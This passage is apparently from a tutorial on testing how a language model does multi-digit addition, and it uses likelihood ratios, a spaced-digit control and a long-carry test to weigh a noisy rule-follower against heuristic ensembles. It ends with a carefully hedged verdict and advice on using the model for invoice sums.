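When testers can't tell how closely their results are related, they can average the ratios instead of multiplying them. For a model that is a noisy rule-follower, each test gives a ratio of 4 with probability 0.2 and a ratio of 0.25 with probability 0.8, so the expected ratio is 1. The expected average is also 1, however closely related the tests are, so the average can reach 20 at most one time in 20. The average here is 4, well short of 20. He and colleagues also average evidence across candidate circuits, because their claim requires only one candidate to work. In their language models, multiplying the evidence instead took 5 to 143 times as many interventions.

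As a control, the tester puts spaces between the digits, so that each digit is its own token, and repeats the three tests with new numbers. Accuracy is now 98.0% on the common numbers and 96.3% on the rare ones. The model gets 272 of 300 twelve-digit sums right. That is 90.7%, with an interval from 86.8% to 93.5%, and a constant error rate predicts almost exactly this accuracy. Only 9 of the 28 errors are larger than one missed or extra carry.

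All three effects have disappeared, so the tester attributes them to the tokens and resets the odds for ordinary digits to 1 to 1. For spaced digits, the three results now favor the noisy rule-follower. One change of format produced all three, so the tester counts them as one piece of evidence, at 4 to 1.

These odds don't carry over to ordinary numbers, because the model may add column by column when each digit has its own token and use other methods when digits share tokens. The control shows that the model has a usable procedure, but not that it uses that procedure on ordinary numbers.

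Finally, the tester checks a rival explanation, that the model looks only one column ahead for carries when the digits are spaced. In 150 new twelve-digit sums, a carry has to pass through four columns that each add up to 9. The model gets 137 of these right (91.3%, with an interval from 85.7% to 94.9%) and 138 of 150 matched sums.

Suppose a model with one-column lookahead would get 75% of the long-carry sums right, roughly as Mistral and Gemma did on three-digit sums of this type, while a noisy rule-follower would get 91%. The ratio is then:

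(0.91 / 0.75)^137 × (0.09 / 0.25)^13 ≈ 550,000

This is overwhelming evidence against one-column lookahead, but much weaker evidence against heuristic ensembles in general, because some ensembles handle long carries well. The tester had estimated that a noisy rule-follower would pass this test with probability 0.8 and an unspecified ensemble with probability 0.4, which gives a ratio of 2. If the two results are independent, multiplying this by the earlier ratio of 4 gives odds of 8 to 1 in favor of the noisy rule-follower for spaced digits.

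### Wording the verdict

"The model has learned to add" and "the model only uses heuristics" would both go beyond this evidence. A usable verdict gives the setting, the inputs, the accuracy and the hypotheses that remain:

These conclusions apply to this model version when it adds two randomly drawn positive whole numbers, answering directly with reasoning off and no tools. With ordinary digits, it got 94.0% of eight-digit sums right (95% interval 91.6% to 95.8%) and 68.0% of twelve-digit sums (62.5% to 73.0%). On these sums, it does not rely on stored answers to whole sums or follow an exact rule. The tests do not show whether it uses heuristics or a rule with errors, because uneven tokens may explain its failures on rare and long numbers. With spaced digits, it got 90.7% of twelve-digit sums right (86.8% to 93.5%). Starting from even odds, the spaced-digit results favor a rule with errors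 over a heuristic ensemble by about 8 to 1, though this figure depends on the tester's estimates. One-column lookahead does not fit these results. The tests did not cover numbers longer than twelve digits, decimals, negative numbers, sums of more than two numbers, other wordings, or sums inside longer documents.

The company can use the accuracy figures to decide whether the model should add invoice amounts, even without knowing how it adds. The model got about a third of ordinary twelve-digit sums wrong, so it shouldn't add these amounts without a calculator. Spacing the digits would reduce the errors to about one in eleven, which is still too many for invoices.
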